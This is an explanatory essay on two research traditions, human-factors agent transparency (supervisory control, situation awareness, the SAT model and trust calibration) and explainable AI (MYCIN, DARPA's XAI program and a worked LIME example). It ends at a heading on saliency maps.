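# Agent Transparency and Explainable AI: Two Research Traditions and How They Are Confused

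## Where the two traditions came from

Agent transparency and explainable AI are two lines of research on how people understand automated systems. Agent transparency is the quality of an interface that lets an operator understand what an automated agent intends, how well it is performing, what it plans to do next and how it reasons. Human factors researchers, who study how people and equipment work together, developed the idea for displays that an operator watches during a task. Explainable AI, or XAI, comes from computer science. Its researchers build models that people can follow and develop methods for giving the reasons or factors behind the output of opaque models.

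If a military program office buying a robotic vehicle to scout ahead of a squad requires it to be "explainable", contractors could read the requirement in two ways. One might deliver a screen that shows the supervising soldier, during the patrol, where the vehicle is going, why it chose that route and what is likely to happen on the way. Another might deliver software that explains the vehicle's decisions after the patrol. The second reading matches part of the XAI program run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. In one of the program's two problem areas, an operator sent autonomous systems on missions. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, place the explanation in an after-action review, where it helps the operator decide which tasks to delegate next time.

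Neither contractor would have misread the word. Each would be drawing on a research tradition that grew up around its own problem.

### The supervisor's problem

The human factors tradition came from the study of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for automation, monitors it and steps in when needed. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff, where a supervisor gives general directions and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, divide the job into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result to plan better. A drone operator, for example, marks a search area on a map, sends it to the drone, watches the flight, takes the controls if the drone drifts toward a power line, and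 draws the next search area differently.

The supervisor can't follow everything, so Sheridan and Hennessy thought a good system would supply exactly the information a particular decision needs, in the most understandable form, with alerts for conditions that require attention. It would also suggest courses of action, or at least lay out the likely results of each.

Automated systems vary widely in how much they leave for the person to do. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, reproduce a ten-step scale of automation that runs from fully manual work to a computer that acts without any human input. At step five the computer acts only with the operator's approval, while at step six it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a limited time.

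Toward the top of that scale, people mostly watch and tend to lose track of what is happening. Steering a vehicle by hand requires a person to process constant feedback. A person who watches the vehicle steer itself processes less, grows complacent if the automation rarely fails, and may lose the manual skill. When the automation does fail, the person is slow to take over or takes over badly, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. For example, an operator who has watched a drone fly itself for an hour may suddenly have to take the controls without knowing how low it has dropped.

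Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Manzey and co-workers in which participants used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulation while also responding to communications. The aid improved their performance on both tasks. But about half of them followed a wrong diagnosis when the aid produced one, and with the most automated version, participants did worse when they had to return to manual work. Manzey's group recommended medium levels of automation wherever operators need to keep their manual skills. Endsley and Kaber (1999) explored intermediate levels for much the same reason in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*.

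Medium automation does not fully solve the problem, though. More automation tends to improve routine performance but worsen recovery after a failure, and the losses seem largest when the machine chooses the action as well as analyzing the information. Designers therefore have a reason to try another remedy, which is to keep the automation and give the person a better view of it.

### What the supervisor needs to know

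The out-of-the-loop operator lacks situation awareness (SA). The engineer Mica Endsley defined it in 1988 at three levels: perceiving what is in a situation, understanding what it means, and projecting what comes next. A drone operator reaches level 1 by noticing that the fuel gauge reads 20 percent, level 2 by understanding that this much fuel won't cover the planned route, and level 3 by foreseeing that the drone will have to turn back before it reaches the target.

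*Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) cites a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where situational awareness (SA) predicted performance. This is good evidence that the concept refers to something real, but the number of studies does not show how strong the link is. Maintaining or improving SA is also a common requirement for military systems under test, according to *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), even though testers have no single standard way to measure it.

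A mental model is a person's understanding of how a system works and where it fails. It lasts longer than SA, which changes from minute to minute. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of an operator who knows that an unmanned vehicle is unreliable in a certain kind of terrain but that it can mark threats accurately with a laser pointer. SA and mental models depend on each other, since the same fuel reading means different things to people with different ideas of how far the drone can fly.

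Mental models are hard to study. Sheridan and Hennessy pointed out that operators often can't describe their own and may act in ways that contradict what they say. One remedy they suggested was to ask operators for predictions instead. For each possible action, the operator estimates how likely each system response is, and researchers compare the estimates with what happens. An operator who makes many confident, wrong predictions is overconfident and needs better training or information.

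Workload is the mental effort a task demands relative to what the operator has available. In an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain that Chen and colleagues review, people supervised missiles in flight while messages interrupted them, and their performance began to fall when they had more than 16 missiles to control. Air traffic control studies had found a similar number, 17 aircraft, manageable. But other researchers put the limit lower for drones, and it drops as the vehicles need more manual control.

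Workload is also the main reason that showing operators more information isn't enough to fix poor awareness. In their 2014 report, Chen and colleagues expected that each addition to a display would give the operator more to read and process. They thought this could be partly avoided by having the computer, rather than the operator, calculate the chances of success, and by combining the information in integrated graphics.

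An operator who can't check everything has to decide when to rely on the machine. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, argued that trust guides this decision when the automation is too complex to understand completely in practice. The aim is trust calibration, which means matching how far a person trusts a system to how reliable it is. An operator with well-calibrated trust accepts a ground robot's threat reports on open road, where it performs well, and double-checks them in rough country, where it doesn't.

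An operator can respond to advice in four ways. Accepting right advice is correct use, and refusing wrong advice is correct rejection. Accepting wrong advice is misuse, which comes from trusting too much, and refusing right advice is disuse, which comes from trusting too little. More trust is therefore not better in itself, because an operator who trusts everything scores perfectly on correct use but never makes a correct rejection.

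Sheridan and Hennessy had recognized most of this twenty years earlier. They noted that an operator acts on how trustworthy the system seems, regardless of how reliable it is, and that one who distrusts it may waste time checking its low-level functions. They also used "transparency" to mean that users can "see through" to the system's workings and have a correct picture of the task. They did not assume that transparency would raise trust, and they acknowledged that the evidence on trust conflicted. They expected novices to distrust a new system, but in a 1982 study relatively inexperienced operators handed a task to an algorithm despite readily available evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves.

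### Programs that could print their reasoning

The explainable AI tradition goes back to the expert systems that AI researchers began building in the 1970s. These programs stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, and their reasoning was easy to print. The best known was MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections and antibiotics.

To settle a question, such as what type of infection a patient had, MYCIN looked for relevant rules and checked their conditions, requesting any missing facts from the doctor. Every step used a rule that a person had written, so the program could record the rules it applied and translate each into readable English. When a doctor asked "why?", MYCIN displayed its current goal and the conditions of the rule it was checking. It could also answer questions such as why it had not reached some other conclusion. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature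 review for the DARPA program, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) consider producing any readable explanation from such a record a substantial advance for its time.

The record often failed to satisfy people because it showed which rule the program had applied but not why the rule was correct. Mueller and colleagues discuss a MYCIN rule that if a patient has an infection and lives in the San Joaquin Valley, a farming region of California, the infection may be fungal. A doctor who asked for an explanation could see that the program had used this rule, but not why the patient's address mattered. A disease-causing fungus lives in the region's soil, but nobody had put this fact into MYCIN because the program didn't need it to reach the right conclusion.

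Other gaps had similar causes. Programmers had written some rules only to make the software work, which meant little to a doctor. The order of a rule's conditions could also encode an unstated diagnostic strategy, such as establishing that there is an infection before asking what kind. The AI researchers Johanna Moore and William Swartout called the underlying mistake the "recap as explanation" myth, the belief that summarizing a program's inner steps is enough to explain its conclusion.

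Doctors did care about explanations. In a ranking of 15 abilities that a diagnostic program might have, explaining its decisions to physicians came first, and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth. Besides any shortcomings in its explanations, Mueller and colleagues list practical obstacles that kept MYCIN from reaching the wards: staff had to enter patient data by hand, the wards had no computer terminals, and a consultation took 20 minutes. They also suspect that the explanations may have been more useful to the people building such systems than to the doctors, since a readable trace helps find a faulty rule.

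A second generation of researchers tried to improve on the trace. Swartout's XPLAIN used background medical knowledge to justify a recommendation. Moore and Swartout wanted explanation to be a dialogue in which the program adapted its answers to the user and handled follow-up questions. Some of this work turned into teaching software such as GUIDON, which worked out which of MYCIN's rules a medical student was overlooking.

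Most of these systems stayed in the laboratory, and when expert systems fell out of favor, work on explaining them declined too. Mueller and colleagues call the period from the early 1990s to the early 2010s an "explainability winter", although some researchers continued this work on probabilistic models and software agents.

Interest came back because AI had changed. Neural networks learn from examples instead of following rules that people wrote. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the network's outputs fit the examples, and the network then computes each decision through a long series of multiplications and additions. An engineer can record every step, but no line in that record corresponds to a statement like "the patient lives in the San Joaquin Valley", so there is nothing to translate into English. A language model can write out its steps in words, but the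 same network generates those words, and nothing guarantees that they match the computation. Gunning and Aha describe such models as high-performing but opaque.

So the new field began at a greater disadvantage than the old one had. Mueller and colleagues thought its researchers might struggle to produce even the kind of explanation that their predecessors had judged inadequate in the early 1980s.

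### Disciplines, sponsors and dates

Engineers and psychologists did most of the work on supervisory control, and military sponsors paid for much of it. Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT, studied undersea vehicles. According to engineers at the Naval Ocean Systems Center, the Office of Naval Research sponsored his undersea research. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people operate remote manipulators and sensors at different degrees of automation. The Army, Navy and Air Force research offices, NASA and the National Science Foundation funded the committee that held the workshop behind the 1984 report. The workshop's nine experts came from universities, NASA, industry and a Danish national laboratory. The field's journals include *Human Factors*, which published Lee and See's review, and *Ergonomics*.

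After 2000 the vehicles were mostly drones and ground robots, and the Army became a central sponsor. Michael Barnes of the Army Research Laboratory introduced the objectives of the workshop that led to the National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005). *Five Things You Should Know About Soldier–Robot Teaming*, by Barnes, Jentsch and colleagues, describes a five-year Army program on how soldiers work with unmanned vehicles. Barnes and his laboratory colleague Jessie Chen then worked on a software agent to help one person supervise several robots, presented in *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010). Both also worked on the 2014 transparency report, which the Office of the Secretary of Defense sponsored. The report introduced the SAT model, which sorts what an agent should show into three levels matching those of SA.

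The explanation tradition came from computer science and was first tested in medicine. Its recent work appears mostly at conferences on machine learning, AI and human-computer interaction, and it has also drawn on cognitive psychology. DARPA became a major sponsor with its 2016 call for proposals, and the first teams started work in May 2017.

| Year | Supervisory control and transparency | Explanation in AI |
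|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Ferrell and Sheridan publish an early account of supervisory control | |
| 1976 | | Edward Shortliffe publishes work on MYCIN |
| 1978 | Sheridan and Verplank review undersea vehicles | |
| 1984 | Sheridan and Hennessy report on the supervisory control workshop | |
| 1988 | Endsley defines SA at three levels | Moore and Swartout criticize "recap as explanation" |
| Early 1990s | | The "explainability winter" begins |
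| 2004 | Lee and See review trust in automation | |
| 2010 | Chen and colleagues review the supervision of unmanned vehicles | |
| 2014 | Chen and colleagues publish the Army's transparency report | |
| 2016 | | DARPA calls for proposals on explainable AI |

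## Agent transparency: what an operator's display should show

In their 2014 Army report, Chen and colleagues defined agent transparency as a quality of the interface rather than the agent. An agent here is software that pursues goals with some independence, whether it plans missions on a computer or drives a robot. Engineers can therefore make a robot's interface more or less transparent without changing how the robot makes decisions. Even a program whose code anyone can read would be opaque to an operator whose screen showed only a dot on a map.

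### Three levels of information

The SAT model sorts the content of such a display into three levels. Level 1 covers what the agent is doing: its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 covers why: the agent's reasoning, and the constraints (such as a no-fly zone) and affordances (helpful features of the surroundings, such as smooth ground) it takes into account. Level 3 covers what will probably happen, including the chance of success and the uncertainty in the prediction.

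These levels match Endsley's levels of SA, but they don't build on each other in the same way. An operator can't understand a fuel reading without having noticed it. By contrast, Chen and colleagues thought an operator short of time might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, not the reasons.

Uncertainty is the hardest part to display because people misread probabilities, especially near the ends of the scale. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the odds of success go from 19:1 to 99:1. The 2014 report recommends special training and the use of ranges and graphics rather than single numbers, but notes that research had not settled on a best format. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes an experiment in which people had to tell hostile contacts, marked with a skull, from friendly ones, marked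 with a dove. Participants did better when a degraded icon was the only sign of uncertainty than when the display also gave a probability.

### The levels on one robot's display

The Autonomous Squad Member (ASM) is a robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad on foot. Army researchers tested its display in simulations with university students and redesigned it as they went. Boyce, Chen and colleagues used an early version in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015). At level 1, four icons turned green, yellow or red to show the state of the robot's perception, battery, mechanical parts and communications. Level 2 added colored regions to the map to show shelling, communications and terrain, with red for hazards such as enemy jamming and green for favorable conditions such as clear radio contact. Level 3 added a second set of icons for the robot's expected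 condition at the end of the route and made uncertain regions semi-transparent.

Soldiers who may come under fire have little time to study a map, so the next version showed the main points in a small panel of pictures they could read at a glance.

| SAT level | Operator's question | What the redesigned ASM display showed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the robot doing? | Current goal, location and resources, and what it detects of the squad and surroundings | Moving to the rally point |
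| 2 | Why? | The main "motivator" behind the action | Saving time |
| 3 | What will happen? | Predicted use of resources and time to arrival | A solid square beside the battery symbol: the robot will lose one unit of charge |
| 3, uncertainty | How sure is that? | Semi-transparent squares and halos | A faint second square: it may lose another unit |

Cha and colleagues point out that this panel showed the winning motivator but not how much weight the robot gave to the others. A soldier could see that the robot was trying to save time, but not that the need to save battery power had almost led it to choose differently. A third version added a row of icons for the facts behind each choice, such as the squad lying down. Showing these facts matters most when the robot misinterprets them. In some test scenarios, the squad got down to crawl under an obstacle, and the robot treated this as a reaction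 to incoming fire. A soldier who can see what the robot is reacting to has a chance to catch the mistake.

The redesigns also expose a weakness in the model, because the same kind of information can be assigned to different levels. Boyce and colleagues had counted hazards in the surroundings as level 2 information. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, report that the redesigned display put what the robot perceived around it in level 1. Adding level 2 therefore meant adding map regions in one experiment and a motivator icon in the next. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, found similar inconsistencies among other SAT displays, and even within single ones, and concluded that experiments had not yet validated the model. These inconsistencies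 are a minor problem for a designer who uses the levels as a checklist, but a serious one for a researcher who treats them as increasing amounts of the same thing.

### Communication in both directions

In the original model, information flows from the agent to the operator. The 2018 revision, the Dynamic SAT model, adds a flow from the operator to the agent. Suppose a planning agent avoids a road because of an old report of enemy troops there, and the operator has newer intelligence that the troops have left. Level 2 information lets the operator see that the old report is shaping the plan, but this helps little unless the operator can also tell the agent to ignore the report.

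Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues therefore wanted people and agents to tell each other their goals, reasoning, projections and who is responsible for each task. They also described how the three levels affect one another during a mission. In their example, a vehicle heading for a sign gets stuck in mud. Its position no longer matches its prediction, so it adopts a new goal of getting out, which changes the constraints it must consider and the outcomes it predicts. The operator should be able to step in at any of these points by changing the plan, questioning the reasoning or correcting the forecast.

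This was more a proposal than a finding. The experiments in the 2018 paper tested displays that informed the operator, and the paper left two-way controls for later studies. The ASM display did show the robot's interpretation of what the squad was doing, which the paper called an initial step.

Joseph Lyons of the Air Force had proposed some of this five years earlier in *Being Transparent about Transparency* (2013), which lists four things a robot should convey about itself: its purpose, current task, method of analysis and understanding of the environment. For example, an operator who sees a search drone hovering in one spot may suspect a fault unless the display shows that it is checking a victim for signs of life. An operator who knows that the drone finds emergencies by combining satellite images with ground sensors can take manual control if they learn that someone has compromised the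 sensors.

Most of that list overlaps with SAT, but Lyons meant more by "purpose" than the current goal. In Lyons's view, operators should know why engineers built the robot and what general rules govern its behavior, including whether it might override a human order. Lyons also wanted the robot to show what it has detected about the operator. A robot that detects that the operator is overloaded might offer to take on more of the work, and one that detects dangerous fatigue might take control. Even the 2018 version of SAT has no counterpart to this. It covers the operator's role and reasoning but not stress or exhaustion. The display would also need to give the operator a way to correct a robot that wrongly classifies them as exhausted.

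Another difference is that Lyons relied on training as well as the display. Training can teach operators a robot's purpose and methods before the mission, which leaves the display free to show what changes. Lyons therefore advised caution about studies in which novices use a robot briefly, because people who understand it well might treat it quite differently. This caution applies to much of the research on SAT, including Boyce and colleagues' experiment, in which the students had about 45 minutes of training.

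Coactive design, a method roboticists published in 2014, starts from how a person and a robot depend on each other. It requires observability, predictability and directability. Each partner should be able to see the relevant parts of the other's state, predict the other's actions well enough to plan around them, and influence what the other does.

Observability and predictability resemble levels 1 and 3 of SAT, but none of the three levels covers directability. Chen and colleagues mentioned it in 2014 as something an interface should support, but a display could satisfy every level of their model without it. A soldier might see that the robot is heading for a ravine, that it is trying to save time and that it will probably fall in, but have no way to stop it. Predictability depends on the robot's behavior as well as its display. If a robot always slows down before it changes course, the squad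 can anticipate a turn without looking at a screen.

Researchers have tested these frameworks unevenly. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work, of which eight used SAT and one used Lyons's model.

### Seeing into and seeing through

So far, "transparency" has meant seeing into the agent. Engineers in some other fields use the word for nearly the opposite, a system so unobtrusive that its user sees through it to the task. When a person operates a robot arm from another room, a system that is transparent in this sense has so little delay and such good feedback that the person seems to handle the object directly. A system that is transparent in the first sense shows the person what the arm's software is doing.

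Which is better depends on whether the person may have to intervene. Electronic stability control in a car automatically corrects for lost traction, and Skraaning and colleagues see little reason to show drivers how it works. A supervisor who may need to overrule a robot has more reason to see how it works. But Skraaning and colleagues also cite a 2009 experiment in a nuclear control-room simulator as evidence that seeing-into displays can overload operators and distract them from their main job.

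To avoid the confusion, they suggest calling the seeing-into sense "apparency", a word they credit to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report. Most researchers have kept "transparency", so a buyer who requires "transparent automation" should specify which sense is meant. Otherwise, a contractor could meet the requirement in the seeing-through sense by hiding the automation completely.

A single display can be transparent in both senses, with an interface that users barely notice and an agent whose plans they can see. The ASM's designers drew on ecological interface design, which represents a job's limits and possibilities in forms people can perceive directly, such as the size or color of a shape. They wanted soldiers to read the icons with so little effort that they could concentrate on the robot's plan.

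### From the operator's goals to the display

The SAT levels give a designer categories of information, but the specific facts in each category come from studying the operator's job. In goal-directed task analysis, a method associated with Endsley, analysts interview experienced operators and break the operators' goals down into decisions. For each decision, they work out what the operator has to perceive, understand and project.

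For example, a soldier supervising a supply robot might have the goal of getting the supplies to the rally point without exposing the squad. To decide whether to allow a detour, the soldier needs to know where the new route goes, what danger it avoids and whether the battery will last. These facts belong to levels 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The exact speed of each wheel doesn't affect the decision, so the display should leave it out.

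The designer then chooses a form that makes the facts easy to use. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal for displaying several unmanned vehicles that an agent could send to a target. A larger icon means the vehicle can arrive sooner, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the mission. An operator can see at a glance why the agent did not choose the closest vehicle. A similar proposal shows fuel as an array of blocks with a red line at the level where the vehicle must refuel. If a new plan would use fuel below that line, the blocks for that fuel turn red.

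Operators can miss useful information when a display presents it poorly. The IMPACT project developed a planning agent to help a person supervise many unmanned vehicles defending a base. In its first experiment, a column of pie charts made participants compare the features of two plans one at a time, and they barely used the map. Cha and colleagues report that the redesign put both plans on the same scales and moved more information onto the map. Linköping University's *Explain yourself*, a project on transparency for safety-critical work, starts from the observation that designers have little guidance on such choices, and involves end users in identifying what a display needs.

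Most of this content requires no access to the inside of a learned model. Navigation equipment supplies the robot's position, and the expected battery level can be calculated from distance and power use. Constraints come from maps and orders, and reliability comes from test records. An outdated weather report is a reason to doubt a plan, whatever kind of software produced the plan. In the study by Boyce and colleagues, the ASM was an icon that followed a predefined path, so they did not need a working robot.

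Level 2 is the difficult one to display. The ASM's designers could show a motivator because its software chose actions by weighing explicit goals. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may contain nothing that corresponds to "saving time". The designer could still show nearby hazards, the robot's orders and its record on similar ground, but an icon for the robot's motive would be a guess. Systems that keep learning add another difficulty, which is how the interface should convey newly acquired abilities. Chen (2021) listed this as an open challenge in *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming*.

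### Measuring what the operator understands

The best-known direct test of SA is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers freeze a simulation at unpredictable moments, blank the screens and question the operator about the situation. They then compare the answers with the simulator's records. Separate questions on perception, comprehension and projection can show where the operator's understanding fails. For instance, an operator might know that the robot has turned left but not why.

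SAGAT only works for tasks that researchers can pause, which rules out most real missions. It also depends on memory, so an operator who knows where to find the battery level but hasn't memorized it will get a question about it wrong, even though they might still supervise the robot well.

The choice of questions matters too. Boyce and colleagues gave three groups of 15 students displays with one, two or all three SAT levels and asked each student eight questions, 18 times each. When asked why the robot's resources had fallen, the group with only level 1 scored 31 percent, while the other two scored 86 and 79 percent. But the level 1 display did not show the hazards responsible, so the correct answer for that group was "I don't know". The gap is good evidence that the other students read the map regions, but it doesn't show that they understood anything else better.

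The researchers decided such questions were unfair and left them out when they compared all three groups. On the four remaining questions, the groups averaged 78, 78 and 76 percent. One of the original eight questions asked how many times the participant had stopped to answer questions, which seems to test memory of the experiment more than understanding of the robot.

Researchers can avoid the freeze by using real-time probes, which are questions asked while the task continues and the displays stay on. They record whether each answer is right and how long it takes. A quick, correct answer suggests that the operator either knew the fact or knew where to look. Probes can also be used outside a simulator, for example over a radio. However, each probe adds to the operator's work and may draw attention to something they had missed. A slow answer may also mean that the operator was busy rather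 than poorly informed. Some researchers reduce this problem by first asking whether the operator is ready and timing the answer only after they say yes.

For workload, researchers often use the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate six things: mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own performance. It is inexpensive and easy to repeat, but it measures how hard a task felt. A rating given at the end can also hide one overwhelming minute, so Boyce and colleagues also collected a quick rating during each scenario. Physical signs can reveal workload that people don't report. Van de Merwe and colleagues mention a study in which pupil size pointed to a possible rise in workload. Even an accurate measure doesn't explain why workload stayed the same. The effort of reading extra information may cancel out the effort saved on calculation.

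Response time is easy to record but hard to interpret alone, because a slow decision can come from a cluttered screen or from a careful check. In one IMPACT experiment, people took longer when the display held more information, but they also made better decisions. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues thought the participants were spending the extra time reading. Whether better decisions justify a few extra seconds depends on the job, since a delay matters far more under fire than when planning a patrol.

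Correct use and correct rejection are the measures closest to a supervisor's job. In the IMPACT experiments, the agent always recommended plan A, but in three of every eight trials, information it lacked made plan B better. A participant who accepted every recommendation would have been right 62.5 percent of the time. That overall score would not show that the participant never rejected a bad recommendation, so researchers need to report both rates.

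They can also combine the rates, using signal detection theory, to separate good judgment from a general willingness to accept advice. The standard measure is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of right advice that the operator accepts, F is the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts, and z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Suppose a new display raises H from 80 to 90 percent but also raises F from 40 to 57 percent. In both cases d′ is about 1.1. Operators have become more trusting without becoming any better at telling good advice from bad.

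Researchers can measure these rates only when they know the right answer, which is often impossible in the field. They also need the agent to fail often enough to count, and people who see it fail in three trials out of eight may stay more alert than those who see one failure a year. Operators can also override a wrong recommendation and then make another wrong choice, which Chen and colleagues list as a separate error.

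The rates also can't show why a display helped. The assumption behind SAT is that transparency improves decisions by improving situation awareness, and testing this requires measuring both decisions and awareness. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five studies that varied the amount of transparency information, and only one of them had measured situation awareness.

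## Explainable AI and the DARPA program of 2017 to 2021

DARPA's explainable AI program started from the machine-learning model, whereas research on agent transparency starts from what an operator needs to know during a task. The program aimed to develop a set of techniques that would make learned models explainable while keeping their performance high, so that the people who depend on such models could, in Gunning and Aha's words, "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" them.

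DARPA defined explainable AI as systems that can explain their reasons to a person, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in the future. The agency considered other names for the program, including "transparent AI", but chose "explainable" because it wanted to make systems understandable through good explanations.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for researchers who hoped to join the program, listed six questions that users ask about AI: why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error. The intended user was someone who relies on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst, rather than an engineer who builds the system.

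### Eleven development teams, one psychology team and an evaluator

DARPA chose eleven teams to build explainable systems. Each had to combine machine learning with research on human-computer interaction, because DARPA wanted both a model that could supply reasons and an interface that could present them. In the 2016 briefing, DARPA expected each team to cost between $800,000 and $2 million a year.

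| Team leader | Problem area | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Both | Neural networks that justify their outputs in words or through visible intermediate steps |
| Charles River Analytics | Both | Causal models built by experimenting on a trained system |
| UCLA | Both | Graphs that break a scene or task into parts |
| Oregon State | Autonomy | Tools for examining the decisions of game-playing agents |
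| PARC | Autonomy | Reviews of a simulated drone's missions |
| Carnegie Mellon | Autonomy | Explanations of agents that learn by trial and error |
| SRI International | Data analytics | Answers about images and video, shown with the visual evidence |
| Raytheon BBN | Data analytics | Links between parts of a network and named concepts |
| UT Dallas | Data analytics | Probabilistic logic models that recognize activities |
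| Texas A&M | Data analytics | Simple models that mimic complex ones |
| Rutgers | Data analytics | Training examples chosen to explain a decision |

A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation. It produced the literature review by Mueller and colleagues and advised the other teams on how to test their systems. The Naval Research Laboratory was the government's independent evaluator.

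In the 18-month first phase, the developers tested their systems on problems they had chosen themselves. DARPA planned to compare the systems on common problems in the second phase, but decided it would learn more from a wide variety of tasks. That choice made it harder to tell whose method worked best.

### Three strategies for explaining a model

The program assumed a tradeoff between accuracy and explainability. A chart in the 2016 briefing put deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, at the accurate but opaque end. It put decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests, at the explainable but less accurate end. Gunning labeled the explainability scale "notional", so the chart showed an expected relationship rather than measured results. DARPA pursued three strategies to give designers more choices between these extremes.

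Deep explanation modifies a neural network so that it learns features people can recognize, or adds a component that produces explanations. Raytheon BBN's team matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. If those neurons respond strongly to a photo, the system can write that the object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. Developers can also train a second network to write the explanation. The progress update *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) includes a caption that identifies a downy woodpecker by its black and white coloring and the red spot on its crown.

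The second strategy is to use an interpretable model, whose structure people can follow. In a small decision tree for a ground robot, one branch might send the robot around any slope steeper than 20 degrees. An engineer can read the rule that caused a detour without a separate explanation. This becomes harder as the model grows, since nobody can follow a tree with thousands of branches.

Model induction leaves the original model unchanged and treats it as a black box. Researchers vary the inputs, record the outputs and fit a simpler model to the results. Charles River Analytics went slightly further by examining how a trained network represents concepts that people use, then adding or removing those concepts to see how the network's behavior changed. Texas A&M trained simple models to imitate complex ones. Model induction can work on almost any system, but the explanation describes the simpler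 model, which may behave differently from the original.

By the end of the program, DARPA had evidence that explainability sometimes improves accuracy. Training a system to produce explanations gives it extra information to learn from, which can help it learn more useful features. The trade-off between explainability and accuracy is therefore not inevitable, though nobody had yet worked out when the benefit appears.

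### How LIME explains one output

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a well-known form of model induction that predates the program. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it as a way to explain a single output of any classifier. It is a post hoc method, meaning that it produces an explanation for an existing model's output separately from the model.

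LIME makes altered copies of an input, runs the original model on each copy and fits a simple model to the results. Copies that are closer to the original count for more. The explanation is the simple model that solves

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

The terms have these meanings:

- x is the input, such as a photo, and ξ(x) is the explanation of the model's output for it.
- f is the original model, which gives the probability of a label such as "truck".
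- G is a family of simple models, and g is one member of it. In the usual version, g adds up a weight for each part of the input that is present.
- πₓ measures how close an altered copy is to x.
- L is the error that g makes in imitating f near x.
- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The usual version allows at most K nonzero weights and rules out anything more complex.

"Argmin" means the choice of g that makes the total in brackets as small as possible. A more complex g can usually imitate f better, but a person will find it harder to read. The error is

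L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy of the input, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which parts of the input the copy keeps. The closeness weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows.

Suppose a drone's image classifier gives a photo a 0.90 probability of showing a truck. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the photo has only two patches, the vehicle and the road, and that the explanation can use two weights. If D is the number of patches grayed out and σ² is about 1.44, a copy of the photo with one gray patch gets a weight of 0.5, and a copy with two gets about 0.06.

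| Vehicle | Road | Classifier's output, f | Closeness weight, π | Simple model's output, g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0.90 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Visible | Gray | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Gray | Visible | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Gray | Gray | 0.06 | 0.06 | −0.10 |

The best-fitting simple model is

g = −0.10 + 0.32 × vehicle + 0.67 × road

where "vehicle" and "road" are 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if it is gray. The road contributes about twice as much to the "truck" label as the vehicle does. An analyst who sees these weights has a reason to doubt the classifier, which may have learned that trucks usually appear on roads. It might miss a truck parked in a field.

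The total weighted error is only about 0.002. The simple model fits the last copy badly, giving it an impossible negative probability, but that copy counts for little because it is far from the original photo. If all four copies counted equally, the weights would be about 0.25 for the vehicle and 0.60 for the road. The attributions therefore depend partly on what the designer treats as "near".

The limit on complexity also affects the explanation. With only one weight allowed, LIME would keep the road and drop the vehicle, and the error would rise to about 0.04. This explanation would be easier to read, but it would wrongly suggest that the vehicle made no difference.

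LIME can reveal faults that an accuracy test misses. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was right on 94 percent of the test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a pattern specific to this collection of posts, which would be useless elsewhere.

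The method also has limits. If a classifier labels sepia photos "retro", graying out patches won't reveal the reason, because the color is everywhere. A sum of weights can't represent a model whose output changes in complicated ways even close to the input. A realistic photo has too many combinations of patches to try them all, so LIME draws a random sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanation, so a small difference between two weights may mean little. In 2016, explaining one output of a large image network took about ten minutes, which is fine for checking a classifier but far too slow for a soldier on patrol.

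### Saliency maps and counterfactuals

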